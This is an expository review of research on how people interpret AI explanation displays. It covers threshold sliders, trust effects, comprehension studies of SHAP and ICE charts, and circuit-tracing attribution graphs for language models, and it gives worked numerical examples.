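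In the defendant tasks, the interactive version let people change details such as age or prior arrests and see the resulting prediction. In the biography task, they could delete words, look up the weight of any word, and use a slider to set how many words the software highlighted, which is a top-k threshold. The static version fixed k at 10.

Each task had 1,296 participants in six groups that differed in the help they received during practice and during the test. Liu and colleagues chose this size to have a 95% chance of detecting a small effect. Interactive explanations did not significantly improve accuracy or reduce overreliance in any task compared with static ones. This is stronger evidence than the null result from 18 people, although the participants were crowd workers, not professionals. People in the interactive groups took longer, about 12 minutes compared with 7.

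People who had interactive explanations were more likely to call the assistance useful in the two defendant tasks. In the biography task, the only one with a threshold slider, neither accuracy nor rated usefulness improved significantly. Participants got the slider together with the other controls, so the experiment can't separate its effect from theirs.

A pilot with 15 people suggests that the controls had so little effect partly because some participants may not have known what to do with them. Some hardly touched the controls, and others played with them at length. One participant said, "I know how it works, but I don't know what I should do."

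In the defendant tasks, Liu and colleagues also asked people which features had most influenced their predictions. In the task about release before trial, people who had used the controls named age and type of offence more often, and prior convictions less often. Prior convictions were among the three features most closely related to the outcome. In the reoffending task, people who had used the controls named race and sex more often. The researchers think interactive explanations may reinforce people's existing biases, though they note that race was related to the outcome in the reoffending data, which may partly justify naming it. They called this part of the study exploratory, and it relied on people's own accounts of their decisions.

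### More detail, more controls and more trust

A designer could also use progressive disclosure, which shows a summary first and lets people open more detail when they want it. *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations* (Anik and Bunt, 2026) tested this with 32 participants, using explanations of an AI system's training data rather than attributions. According to the study's project page, *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* (2026), the study compared summaries with detailed explanations, and fixed displays with progressive disclosure.

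People preferred the detailed explanations even though they took more mental effort. With them, people also rated their trust in the system, its fairness and their own understanding higher. Progressive disclosure did not effectively reduce the effort, but people felt that they learned more with it. Anik and Bunt conclude that designers should embrace detail instead of minimising it. This challenges the common assumption that showing less is better for users, at least when an explanation consists mostly of facts to read. The finding may not carry over to the engineer's heatmaps, because a saliency map has thousands of values that nobody reads one by one.

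Increasing people's trust in an AI system is only desirable if the system deserves it. In *Trust Junk and Evil Knobs*, Wall, Matzen and colleagues (2024) reviewed 65 papers and found nine common claims about what makes people trust AI systems, including more views of the data, greater transparency and interactivity. They compare these design choices to knobs that help up to a point but mislead when turned too far. They use "trust junk" to mean a display that raises trust but has no meaningful connection to the model or the data.

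Wall and colleagues warn that interactivity can give people an illusion of control. An extreme case is a placebo button, like those at some pedestrian crossings that do nothing when pressed. They also suggest that when one action changes many views at once, people may trust the system simply because it seems to respond to them. They cite some supporting evidence from a study in which forecasters thought an algorithm performed better if they could adjust its forecasts. In another study they cite, giving feedback to a model lowered people's trust, perhaps because it made them notice errors. Wall and colleagues have not yet validated their framework of knobs.

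A threshold slider reveals values that the explanation method really computed, but it has no effect on the model. An engineer may feel that she is probing her classifier when she is only redrawing one result. Someone who picks new patches in Nguyen and colleagues' interface may get a different label, which can surprise them in a way that a redrawn mask can't.

Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, tested the effect of adding information without giving people interactive controls. Their model used only race and gender to predict whether law graduates would pass the bar exam. It predicted that Black men would fail and everyone else would pass. One group of 28 people saw a candidate's profile, the prediction and a few facts about the model's origin. A second group of 27 also saw accuracy statistics. A third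 group of 28 saw all of this plus profiles of similar candidates and charts of the candidate's scores. The additions were accurate but did not help people judge whether the model was fair.

People who saw everything accepted 89.3% of the model's errors, compared with 75.3% in the other two groups. They also reported more trust than people who saw the least. In the group with the least information, 12 of 28 people noticed a problem with race or gender, a higher share than in either of the other groups. The groups were small, but the result shows why the higher trust ratings in Anik and Bunt's study can't settle whether detail helps, since relevant and irrelevant detail can both raise them. *Healthy skepticism in AI* (2026) argues that research on visualising AI has concentrated on building trust and should also support scepticism, though this is a position rather than an experimental result.

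### Tuning until the picture fits

Panigrahi and colleagues warn that people might keep editing a bird with the counterfactual menus until the explanation agrees with what they already thought. They did not test this, and their example does not involve the filter, but a threshold slider makes it easy to make the same mistake.

The engineer expects her classifier to rely on the bird. She moves the slider until the mask covers the bird and counts the fit as evidence that she was right. If the map had been different, she would have stopped at a different setting and might have reached the same conclusion. She can infer from the fit that no part of the background has a higher value than any part of the bird, since otherwise no setting could isolate the bird. The background could still have much of the attribution, as in the ten-region example, where it had almost half.

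An invented example illustrates how much the search weakens the evidence. Suppose a classifier relies on the bird alone in 50 photographs and on both the bird and the water in another 50. With a threshold fixed in advance, the mask fits the bird in 45 photographs from the first group and 5 from the second, so a fit means a 90% chance (45 out of 50) that the classifier relied on the bird alone. Now suppose the engineer adjusts the threshold for each photograph and finds a fit in all 50 of the first group and 40 of the second. A fit then means a 56% chance (50 out of 90), only slightly above the 50% chance before she looked at any masks.

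A freely chosen threshold weakens the evidence as a matter of arithmetic, but none of these studies tested whether people overlook this when they use a slider. The closest evidence comes from an earlier experiment by Anik and Bunt, in which 39 people critiqued an automated hiring system. Some read a narrative about its training data, while others had the information in a question-and-answer format. *Does Explanation Presentation Format Affect How Users Assess and Understand AI?*, a project page on this work, reports that people with the question-and-answer format felt more in control and made more specific criticisms, but investigated only what they already suspected and missed problems they did not know to ask about. Similarly, an engineer who has never thought about the water has no reason to lower the threshold to look for it.

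### Seeing several thresholds

The engineer can also use the slider to find the fault, by moving it through all its settings before she decides. She will then see how soon the water appears after the bird. In the ten-region example, only cut-offs between 42% and 50% of the maximum isolate the bird, whereas the model that ignores the background gives the same mask at any cut-off up to 52%. A wide range of cut-offs that isolate the bird is therefore more reassuring than a narrow one, but she can't tell from the final mask how wide the range is.

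A designer could show people the range of masks by printing several side by side at fixed cut-offs, much like Zhao and colleagues' grid of settings. The engineer could then no longer choose which picture to display, but she might still pay attention only to the one that suits her.

How many masks to show is unclear. Wall and colleagues discuss a study of COVID-19 forecast charts in which trust and the accuracy of people's predictions rose with the number of forecasts shown, then levelled off at six to nine. Charts with more than nine were hard to use. People most trusted charts with a single forecast, or with only a 95% confidence interval, but made poor predictions from them. This supports showing more than one view, but fewer masks than forecasts might be enough, because each mask in a series contains all the stricter ones, whereas forecasts can disagree.

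The slider's starting position may matter too. If it starts with only the most important regions, someone who stops as soon as the bird is covered never sees the water. Starting with the full map shows everyone the water at least once, but makes the first view more crowded. Panigrahi and colleagues' advice to avoid overwhelming people supports starting with fewer regions, but the full map seems the safer default for finding faults. Comparing the two would require classifiers with known faults and a count of how many people catch those faults from each starting position.

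## Comprehension tests and observation: what people wrongly infer from explanation displays

The experiments so far scored people on what they did with an explanation, while comprehension tests measure what people think it means. Someone can read every value in a chart correctly and still draw a conclusion the chart does not support.

Kulesza and colleagues (2013) distinguished sound explanations, which are true to the model, from complete ones, which describe all of it. A sound explanation can still leave out much of the model, and viewers then tend to fill the gaps themselves.

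### Data scientists and specialists

Expertise does not reliably prevent such mistakes. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur et al., 2020) used interviews and a survey to study how data scientists work with interpretability tools. According to the summary in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik et al., 2021), even data scientists and machine learning engineers took the tools' pictures at face value and failed to use them effectively to find problems in the data or the model. The pictures encouraged quick judgements instead of careful analysis. The same paper mentions an evaluation of explanations for fraud detection, in which users did not question the explanations even when the researchers tried to provoke them to.

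Showing several explanations side by side might make people more sceptical, because explanation methods often disagree. *XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that does this for random forests, which combine many decision trees. The interface divides each feature's values into ranges and, for each of three attribution methods, draws a heatmap of the average attribution in each range. Squares on top of the heatmaps show how many of the model's decision rules refer to each range.

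Three specialists tried the interface and found it useful for identifying influential features and avoiding too much trust in predictions. The one without a background in explainable AI found it harder to connect the rules with the attributions. These comments are encouraging, but they don't show that the specialists read the display correctly. For example, a large square means that many rules mention a range, but Kathirgamanathan and colleagues warn that the range may not have a large effect on the prediction. Averaging can also make a feature look irrelevant when its attribution is +0.2 for half the cases in a range and −0.2 for the other half, because the average is zero.

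### The illusion of explanatory depth

People often believe they understand how something works until they have to explain it. Rozenblit and Keil (2002) called this the illusion of explanatory depth. In their experiments, laypeople rated their own knowledge lower after trying to explain a device or a natural phenomenon. One suspected cause is that people who can name the main parts of a system assume they also know how the parts work together. An attribution chart gives viewers this kind of partial knowledge, since it lists the features but doesn't show how they interact.

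Chromik and colleagues tested whether SHAP explanations of single cases produce this illusion. Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests with a random forest's estimate of each borrower's risk of default. The software shaded the features red or blue according to their SHAP values and left out effects smaller than one percentage point. Participants could also load other requests and try out invented ones.

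In the online study, 107 people rated their understanding of the model five times, on a scale from 1 to 7. Another 40 people did the study with a moderator and skipped the first stage. The table shows the average ratings.

| Rating given after | Online | Moderated |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing predictions without explanations | 4.33 | – |
| Exploring the SHAP display | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| Writing an explanation of the model | 4.61 | 3.95 |
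| Answering eight questions about its predictions | 4.63 | 4.10 |
| Seeing their results | 3.64 | 3.73 |

Between exploring the display and seeing their results, 72% of the online participants and 63% of the moderated ones lowered their rating by at least one level. The overall drop was significant in both studies (p < 0.001). The online participants' final average rating was lower than their average before they saw any explanation. Online participants had answered an average of 2.66 of the eight questions correctly and moderated participants 2.85, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing.

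Writing an explanation significantly lowered ratings only in the moderated study, where people spent an average of 10.9 minutes on it, compared with 6.7 minutes online. Asking reviewers to write down how a model works may therefore do little to correct overconfidence if they rush.

The drop shows that people had overrated themselves, but its size is hard to interpret. The researchers had told participants that a rating of 4 meant understanding the relative importance of the features. Six of the eight questions asked them to place a predicted risk within a band of about 20 percentage points, which takes more than knowing which features matter most. The study also had no group that went through every stage without SHAP values, so it can't show how much of the illusion came from the display. Online participants' ratings rose by 0.42 points when they got the display, but some of that rise may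 have come from the extra time.

Six of the moderated participants thought aloud, and their comments show how they generalised from single cases. Some assumed that a feature's effect always goes in one direction as its value rises, and called the model illogical when it didn't. Others remembered a striking combination, such as self-employed people in rural areas being high risk, and missed that another feature, such as gender, also played a part. All six realised that features interacted, but often overestimated or underestimated how much.

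### Reading more into a chart than it shows

Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested separately whether people understand what an explanation states and whether they recognise what it leaves unspecified. Their 200 participants saw four kinds of explanation:

- the structure of the model itself
- a plot of the decision surface, which shows the outputs the model gives for different inputs
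- a counterfactual, which is the smallest change to an input that would produce the desired output
- the importance of each feature

The models were simple enough to explain faithfully, so participants' mistakes could not come from unfaithful explanations. For each explanation, participants judged one statement about information it contained and one about information it lacked, and reported their confidence.

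With all four kinds of explanation, people found it easier to identify what was there than what was missing. Feature importance and decision surfaces were easier to understand than counterfactuals and model structures, but they also misled people more often about unspecified information. This comparison uses only one statement of each type per explanation, and some false conclusions may have been more tempting than others.

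The confidence ratings are more worrying for anyone who relies on human reviewers. People who correctly judged statements about information in the explanation were more confident than those who judged them incorrectly. The reverse was true for statements about missing information, so a team that gave more weight to confident reviewers would favour those who had misread the explanation.

A chart of attributions can't show people what to change. Suppose a credit model adds up separate points for each feature. It gives 4 points for one bank account, 7 for two, 10 for three, 7 for four and 4 for five, and the average applicant gets 7. An applicant with one account and an applicant with five both have an attribution of 4 − 7 = −3. Their bars in the chart are identical, but the first would gain points by opening an account and the second by closing one.

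In *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026) showed participants SHAP charts explaining the predicted price of a house and asked what would happen to the prediction if a feature's value increased. SHAP values alone can't answer this, but 91% of participants expected the price to rise or fall. The researchers suspect that people used common sense, for example that more crime lowers house prices. If so, the participants were answering about real houses, and the model may behave differently.

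The study mainly aimed to compare three kinds of chart. A bar chart shows each attribution separately. A waterfall plot starts from the base value and adds the attributions one by one until it reaches the prediction. A force plot puts everything on a single line, with positive and negative attributions pointing in opposite directions. Each participant used two of the three charts and answered nine questions about each: two on the size of the attributions, four on their sign, and three on how they add up.

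Collaris and colleagues report their results as a regression. For a typical participant in the first experiment, which had 267 people, it implies roughly these shares of correct answers:

| Chart | Size | Sign | Adding up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar chart | 87% | 44% | 49% |
| Waterfall plot | 88% | 47% | 56% |
| Force plot | 77% | 44% | 40% |

People did worse with the force plot, especially when they saw it first. They did not differ significantly between bar charts and waterfall plots when these came first, but did slightly better with waterfall plots on sign and adding up when these came second. So people lost little by using the simpler bar chart, which leaves out the running total.

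The low scores for sign come partly from the questions about raising a feature's value, which the researchers counted in this category. Another question asked for the smallest set of features that would put the price above a given value, and 52% of participants gave answers that would be correct if the word "smallest" were ignored. A low comprehension score can therefore come from misreading the question rather than the chart.

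A second experiment with 279 people used redesigned waterfall and force plots, but the results did not notably improve. Across both experiments, people who knew more about AI rated the charts as more informative but answered slightly fewer questions correctly. The effect was small, and participants rated their own knowledge of AI, but the finding is consistent with what Kaur and colleagues saw among data scientists.

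### How people fill the gaps

In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people without machine learning training to find out how such conclusions arise. The participants considered a fictional applicant for a higher credit card limit, to whom a model had given a score of 31. They saw three explanations, one at a time: a SHAP bar chart, a counterfactual and an individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot, which is a curve showing how the score would change if one feature varied and the others stayed the same.

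For each explanation, participants answered four questions using only what they could see, and explained their reasoning. No explanation contained the answers to all four. The table shows how many of the nine people drew an unsupported conclusion. A dash means the explanation supported an answer.

| Question | SHAP chart | Counterfactual | ICE plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which features had the biggest impact? | – | 7 | 9 |
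| Did the current value help or hurt the score? | – | 4 | 6 |
| Would a higher value raise or lower the score? | 4 | 1 | – |
| What change would bring the score to 50? | 3 | – | – |

People usually interpreted the displayed information correctly. When it did not answer the question, they made up a rule for reading the display and rarely concluded that the answer was missing. One person reasoned that the feature with the steepest ICE curve must have affected the score the most. This rule fails in the bank account example. An applicant with two accounts is on a steep part of the curve, since one account more or less would change the score by 3 points, but the attribution is zero because two accounts earn exactly the average of 7 points. All nine people also assumed that one applicant's curves applied to other applicants.

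Xuan and colleagues call such explanations leaky, after a term from software design. An explanation leaks when people can't interpret it correctly without knowing about something it hides. A SHAP chart leaks when someone wants to know which features to change, but not when they want to know which features contributed most. Whether an omission does harm therefore depends on what the viewer wants to find out.

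The interviews also suggest that supplying the missing information isn't enough. In the second stage, participants saw all three explanations together, which between them answered every question. They tended to choose one that made sense to them and use it for everything. They treated the other explanations as confirmation if these seemed to agree with it, and ignored them if not. One person had wrongly inferred the ranking of features from the ICE plot and took its apparent agreement with the SHAP chart as proof that this reading was valid. Ignoring explanations that disagree is a problem for interfaces such as XALIGN, which rely on people to notice disagreements, although specialists may do better than these nine laypeople.

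In the third stage, participants could ask a chatbot questions, and it answered each one with a suitable explanation. Misunderstandings often persisted. One participant read about feature importance but still believed that the features in the counterfactual were the important ones, because the chatbot had never explained why a counterfactual can't show importance.

### Correcting the inference

Xuan and colleagues then built a different chatbot, the Explanation Navigator. It compares each question with a stored description of what the current explanation can and can't support. If the explanation can't support an answer, the chatbot tells the user why and then presents another explanation that can. Separate software computes the explanations, so the chatbot's language model does not have to invent the values.

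They tested it online with 316 people. Half saw SHAP charts and half saw ICE plots, and each half was split into three groups. The first group got the explanation with a brief note on what it communicates, the second could also question a chatbot that only pointed out the explanation's limits, and the third used the full Explanation Navigator. People in the chatbot groups had to ask at least five questions about each of two applicants. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants without a chatbot. For six of these questions, the right answer was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table shows how often people chose that answer.

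| Explanation | Note only | Limits pointed out | Full Explanation Navigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP chart | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| ICE plot | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

All the differences between the three groups were significant for both kinds of explanation. The guidance helped a great deal, but people who had used the full version still missed more than a third of these questions. They had not simply learned to answer "cannot tell" to everything, because that would have lowered their scores on the four questions that the explanation did answer. For SHAP charts, accuracy on those questions rose from 67.6% with the note to 80.4% with the full version. (The paper also gives overall accuracies of 49.3% and 76.0% for these two groups. The separate scores imply about 44% and 72%, so one set of figures may contain an error.)

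Part of the improvement over the note may come from practice, since people in the chatbot groups spent five or six minutes longer on the study. Comparing the two chatbot groups is fairer because they took similar amounts of time. This comparison suggests that people learn the limits of one explanation better when they also see another that answers their question. The evidence that extra explanations alone don't work comes only from the nine interviews, because every online group that received extra explanations was also told about the limits of the first one.

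In the chat logs, 77.5% of people's questions went beyond what the current explanation could answer, according to a language model's classification. The researchers treat this figure as exploratory because the model may have misclassified some questions.

None of these participants looked at an image mask, but the same kind of question can be asked about one. If the engineer's mask covers only the bird and someone asks whether her classifier also relies on the water, the right answer is "cannot tell from this mask", because the water may score just below the threshold.

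### When better comprehension lowers trust

Understanding an explanation better can make people trust the model less, which is desirable if the model is flawed. Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, studied this with 818 people, mostly non-experts. The participants saw explanations of a model that recommended whether to grant loans. The researchers had trained it on census data without correcting for bias, and it favoured men. In one pair of cases, a man and a woman differed only in sex, but the model recommended a loan for only one of them.

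In the first part, 438 people each saw one of six displays made with five tools. The researchers measured comprehension by asking whether the model would approve the loan, which feature had the most predictive power, and which features made approval more or less likely. Average scores were highest for LIME (41.2), followed by SHAP waterfall plots (39.7), SHAP force plots (38.7) and ELI5 tables of contributions (36.3). Scores were much lower for Ceteris-Paribus profiles (23.9), which are ICE curves for a single case, and Anchors (23.0), which gives conditions that nearly guarantee the same output. With both of these displays, people had to infer the size and direction of effects.

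The force plot did much better here than in the study by Collaris and colleagues, possibly because this model had only 5 features and the house-price model had 12. The force plot puts the features on a single line, which gets crowded quickly.

The low score for Ceteris-Paribus profiles also depends on what counts as a right answer. Kaufman and colleagues taught participants to judge a feature's impact by how much its curve moved up and down. In the Explanation Navigator study, the correct response was that such a curve can't show how important a feature was to the current prediction. The same answer could therefore be marked right in one study and wrong in the other. Kaufman and colleagues treat importance as how much the output could change, while the Explanation Navigator study treats it as how much the current value contributed, and many people looking at a chart won't know which one it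 shows.

Displays that people understood better led to less trust in the model, largely because people noticed its bias. Three follow-up experiments tested whether these links were causal. The effects below are in standard deviations, so they show how large a change was compared with the usual variation between people:

- Making implicit information explicit helped people detect the bias (0.22).
- Making the model fairer increased trust (0.44).
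- Changing the display so that people perceived less bias also increased trust (0.19), although the model was just as biased and comprehension hardly changed.

These effects are modest, but the last one shows that a designer can gain trust by making a fault less noticeable. A team that chose displays by how much people trusted the model could end up with one that hides the model's bias.

In this study, people perceived more bias when displays used fewer visual elements, even if their comprehension stayed the same. In the bar exam experiment by Correll and colleagues, accurate but irrelevant material made people accept more of a discriminatory model's errors. These results support removing clutter, but not removing the attribution that reveals the discrimination.

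### Ratings of simplified output

Researchers often ask people only whether a display is easy to interpret. *Enhancing the Interpretability of Rule-Based Explanations Through Information Retrieval* (Umbrico, Coraci and colleagues, 2025) asked only this about a model that predicts the risk of arm swelling after radiotherapy for breast cancer. The model has 301 rules, several of which may apply to one patient. To simplify its output, the researchers grouped related inputs into factors, such as smoking, and gave each factor a relevance score. For four realistic patients, thirty people saw the raw rules, a radar chart of the factors and a list of the factors with percentages.

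On five-point scales, participants rated both simplified versions as significantly more interpretable and more useful than the rules. Ratings did not differ significantly between the radar chart and the list, or between AI experts and other participants. Umbrico and colleagues conclude that thoughtful simplification does not undermine the accuracy of the content. Their study can't support this, because participants never answered questions about what the output meant.

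For a patient with a predicted risk of 27%, the list shows "never smoker" with a weight of 77% and the number of lymph nodes involved with a weight of 100%. The weights don't add up to 100%, and they don't show whether a factor raised or lowered the risk. A reader could easily take 77% as a share of the prediction, or assume that never having smoked protected the patient.

High ratings also can't reveal a fault in the simplification itself, because the people who gave them saw only the finished list. The method uses a formula from document search that gives high values to words concentrated in a few documents. It then reverses the scale, so that factors common to many rules should come out as more relevant. But the original value also rises with the share of a rule's conditions that concern a factor, so reversing the scale penalises factors with a larger share. Suppose seven rules with equal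 weight apply to a patient. Before the reversal, a factor that accounts for a tenth of the conditions in one rule gets a value of about 0.004, and a factor that accounts for half the conditions in four rules gets about 0.023. The published formula therefore ranks the rare factor as more relevant.

Ratings do carry some information, since Collaris and colleagues found that people who rated a chart as more informative tended to answer more questions correctly. But in Baer and colleagues' experiment, ratings tracked performance only when the explanation was fully faithful. In the Explanation Navigator study, people who had used the full version recognised the limits of a SHAP chart more than twice as often as those who had only the note, yet the groups' ratings of how easy the explanations were to understand did not differ significantly. Ratings measure whether people find a display clear, but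 only questions with known answers can test whether they have understood it. For the list of risk factors, one such question would be whether never having smoked raised or lowered this patient's predicted risk, and the right answer would be "cannot tell from this list".

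## Case studies from language models: pruned graphs and simplified stand-ins

A viewer can use a slider to restore the parts of a heatmap that a threshold hides, but explanations of language models lose much more before anyone sees them. An attribution graph can have thousands of parts, so the person who checks it usually also decides which parts to merge, what to call them and which to leave out.

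A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. The text passes through a stack of layers, each containing many neurons, which are units whose activity is a single number.

### Two early warnings

Researchers often try to find out what a neuron responds to by running a large collection of text through the model and reading the passages that activate the neuron most. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues showed that this can mislead, using Google's language model BERT and text from several datasets. A neuron's top passages within one dataset often shared a theme obvious enough for a reader to label the neuron with confidence, but its top passages in another dataset suggested a different theme. Random combinations of neurons produced the same illusion.

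Part of the reason is that each dataset covers only a narrow slice of English, so its top passages show what a neuron responds to within that slice. Reading only these passages is also a form of top-k thresholding, which hides all the text on which the neuron is moderately active.

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023), Friedman and colleagues warned that studying a simplified stand-in for a model can lead to wrong predictions about how the model handles new kinds of data. They trained small language models on controlled tasks, such as matching nested brackets and completing computer code, and then simplified them, for example by keeping only the main directions in which a model's internal states varied, or by replacing similar states with one typical state. The stand-ins matched the models well on familiar data but less well on new kinds of data,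 such as more deeply nested brackets. In some cases the model coped with the new data and the stand-in failed, and in others the stand-in did better.

Researchers kept using top passages and stand-ins but added three safeguards, all of which circuit tracing uses. They looked for units that are easier to label than neurons, tracked what a stand-in gets wrong, and tested their conclusions on the original model.

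### From Dallas to Austin

*Circuit Tracing*, a 2025 paper by Ameisen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, described the method of that name. A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* by Lindsey and colleagues, applied it to the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one example, the model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas and answers "Austin". It might first work out that the state is Texas, or it might have memorised a direct link between the two cities. We can't tell which from the output alone, because neither the question nor the answer mentions Texas.

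The method has six steps, and most of them lose information:

1. Researchers train a transcoder, a second network that imitates part of each layer but has only a few active units at a time. These units, called features, are usually easier to name than neurons. The imitation is imperfect. In a research model with 18 layers, the version built from features predicted the same next token as the original only about half the time.
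2. For each prompt, the software adds back whatever the transcoder missed, so that the stand-in gives exactly the model's output on that prompt. The corrections appear in the graph as error nodes, which have influence but no readable meaning.
3. The software records which earlier tokens the model drew on at each point, a process called attention, and holds these choices fixed. The graph can then show what information moved from "Dallas" to the end of the sentence, but not why the model looked at "Dallas".
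4. It calculates how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output. Features that were inactive on this prompt don't appear, even if their absence mattered.
5. It prunes the graph by removing nodes and connections with little influence.
6. A person reads the top passages for the remaining features, names them, and groups related ones into supernodes.

The researchers then test the resulting explanation by changing a supernode's activity in the original model and checking whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

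In the simplified Dallas graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and features for the word "capital" activate a group that promotes the names of capitals. Both routes lead to a group that promotes "Austin". The graph also has a direct connection from "Dallas" to that last group, so the model seems to use both the intermediate step and the shortcut. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with California features taken from another prompt, the model output "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the Texas group represents the state for this question, but it does not show that the graph includes everything else that contributed to the answer.

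Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that they got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they think their findings capture a small fraction of what happens in the model. They also describe grouping as a matter of human judgement.

The stand-in in step 2 matches the model exactly because the software adjusts it to match on each prompt separately, so it doesn't protect against the problem that Friedman and colleagues found. A correct graph for Dallas doesn't show that the model also uses the state as an intermediate step when asked about Chicago.

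Most published graphs also explain short prompts. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wanted to explain errors on realistic tasks, including a set whose inputs averaged more than 12,000 tokens. They considered that transcoder graphs needed too much computation and human expertise for this, so they used a coarser graph with one node for each token position at each layer. They found it informative for some errors but not all.

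### What a pruning threshold does to the story

Pruning uses the cumulative rule from the formal analysis, applied to each node's influence on the output. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, set out the calculation for image generators, and it works the same way for language models. If A(i→j) is the contribution of node i to node j, the software first converts the contributions to each node into shares:

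w(i→j) = |A(i→j)| / Σₖ |A(k→j)|

It then multiplies the shares along every path from a node to the output and adds up the results. If W is the matrix of all the shares, this gives

W + W² + W³ + … = (I − W)⁻¹ − I

where W² covers paths with two steps, W³ covers paths with three, and I is the identity matrix.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that "Austin" gets 50% of its input from "Texas", 30% from "say a capital" and 20% directly from "Dallas". "Texas" gets 90% from "Dallas" and 10% from "state", and "say a capital" gets 80% from "capital" and 20% from "state". The influence of "Dallas" on "Austin" is then 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.65.

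| Node | Influence on "Austin" | Cumulative share |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 0.65 | 36% |
| Texas | 0.50 | 64% |
| say a capital | 0.30 | 81% |
| capital | 0.24 | 94% |
| state | 0.11 | 100% |

A threshold of 0.7 keeps the top three nodes. A threshold of 0.4 keeps only "Dallas" and "Texas", so the graph shows a chain from Dallas through Texas to Austin but not why the model named the capital instead of Houston. A reader who already knows the question may not notice that this explanation is missing.

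The influences in the table add up to 1.80, because a path counts once for every node on it. A threshold of 0.7 therefore doesn't mean the graph explains 70% of the output. The formula also ignores signs, so a node that pushes against "Austin" ranks as highly as one that supports it equally strongly. A reader has to check the sign of each connection to tell them apart.

The threshold greatly affects the size of real graphs. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, studied Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. At a threshold of 0.7, the graphs they compared with human work had about 585 features. At 0.4, a graph typically had 40 to 80 nodes, and the one for Dallas had 42 features.

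### Grouping by people and by a language model

Patel and colleagues, citing Lindsey and colleagues, report that fully annotating one graph by hand can take a researcher one to two hours. They tested how much of this work the language model GPT-5 mini could do. For each feature, the model reads five top passages and the tokens that the feature promotes or suppresses, then writes a short description. It groups the 50 most influential features, assigns the rest to those groups or leaves them out, then merges groups and drops irrelevant ones. This costs about 5 cents for a small graph and 60 cents for a large one.

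The researchers compared the results with 15 graphs that people had annotated. They also ran two tests on each supernode, both using a written description of it. In one, a judge had to pick which one of ten features belonged to the supernode. In the other, the judge had to pick which five of ten passages activated its features.

| Who made the groups | Right feature | Right passages | Features grouped | Groups |
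|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 66.6% | 81.8% | 33.7 | 6.6 |
| GPT-5 mini, top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% | 26.9 | 7.1 |
| GPT-5 mini, top 100 features | 83.1% | 82.1% | 48.5 | 7.1 |
| GPT-5 mini, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% | 207.5 | 8.3 |
| Random groups | 22.1% | 54.7% | – | – |
| Guessing | 10% | 50% | – | – |

Patel and colleagues conclude that the automatic groups are at least as interpretable as the human-made ones. But a language model wrote the descriptions, even for the groups that people made, and the judge in both tests was also a language model. The scores measure how well one language model can use another's descriptions. No one measured whether these groups would help a human reader understand a graph better.

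The feature test also favours the automatic method. GPT-5 mini formed its groups by comparing feature descriptions, and the judge chose among the same kind of descriptions. People may have grouped features using information that isn't in the descriptions, such as where a feature sits in the graph or what it influences. The wrong options were drawn from ungrouped features. Human-annotated graphs leave hundreds of features ungrouped, and some of these may fit the group being tested. The passage test depends less on the descriptions, and the two methods scored about the same on it. With a different judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, the human groups scored slightly higher on passages, at 72.0% compared with 70.9%.

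The groupings also differ in content. For a French prompt asking for the season after spring, people formed a broad group for words about times of year, while GPT-5 mini formed one for saying "summer". For a French sentence about the sport Michael Jordan plays, it added a group for "football", a competing wrong answer. For prompts asking which language goes with a country, it made separate groups for countries, nationalities and languages, while people made broader ones. None of these choices is clearly right. A specific label makes a graph easier to follow but commits the annotator to a stronger claim about what the features do.

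GPT-5 mini forms the groups with access to the prompt and the three most likely outputs of the model being explained. It is instructed to produce a cohesive graph that highlights the prompt's main meaning, leave out most grammatical features, and drop groups with no clear connection to the prompt's chain of reasoning. The method therefore carries a risk of tuning the graph until it fits an expectation. If something unexpected had pushed the model towards "Austin", GPT-5 mini might judge it irrelevant and drop it. The instructions do make exceptions for some surprises, such as competing answers and neighbouring states.

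### Finding a known step

Patel and colleagues then wrote 100 questions like the one about Dallas, half with an American state as the intermediate step and half with a country. The automatic method produced a supernode for the right state or country in 97 of them. In two others, the pruned graph contained a suitable feature, but GPT-5 mini had not put it in a supernode. In the last, the pruned graph contained no such feature, and the count can't show whether the model had skipped the intermediate step or pruning had removed the feature.

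The supernodes also affected the model's output. Switching one off lowered the probability of the right answer, and doubling its activity raised that probability. This held both for questions the model answered correctly and for those it got wrong.

These results are good, but the researchers knew what to look for, so they are weaker evidence of whether the method would reveal a step that nobody expected. Patel and colleagues looked for unexpected steps using 1,000 sentence beginnings from Wikipedia. Another language model, GPT-5.4, rated how interesting each annotated graph was, and the researchers used these ratings to choose ten graphs to read themselves. They found two of the ten interesting.

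One of these graphs was for a sentence about a highway that follows "the North", which Gemma continued with "Fork". The graph contained several groups of features about rivers, although the text had not mentioned water. When the researchers let the model continue, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River", which they took as a sign that it had been planning ahead. But many places called North Fork are rivers, so the model may instead associate the phrase with water. The researchers did not report switching off the river features to see whether the continuation changed. They present circuit tracing as a way to generate hypotheses, and planning should be treated as a hypothesis here.

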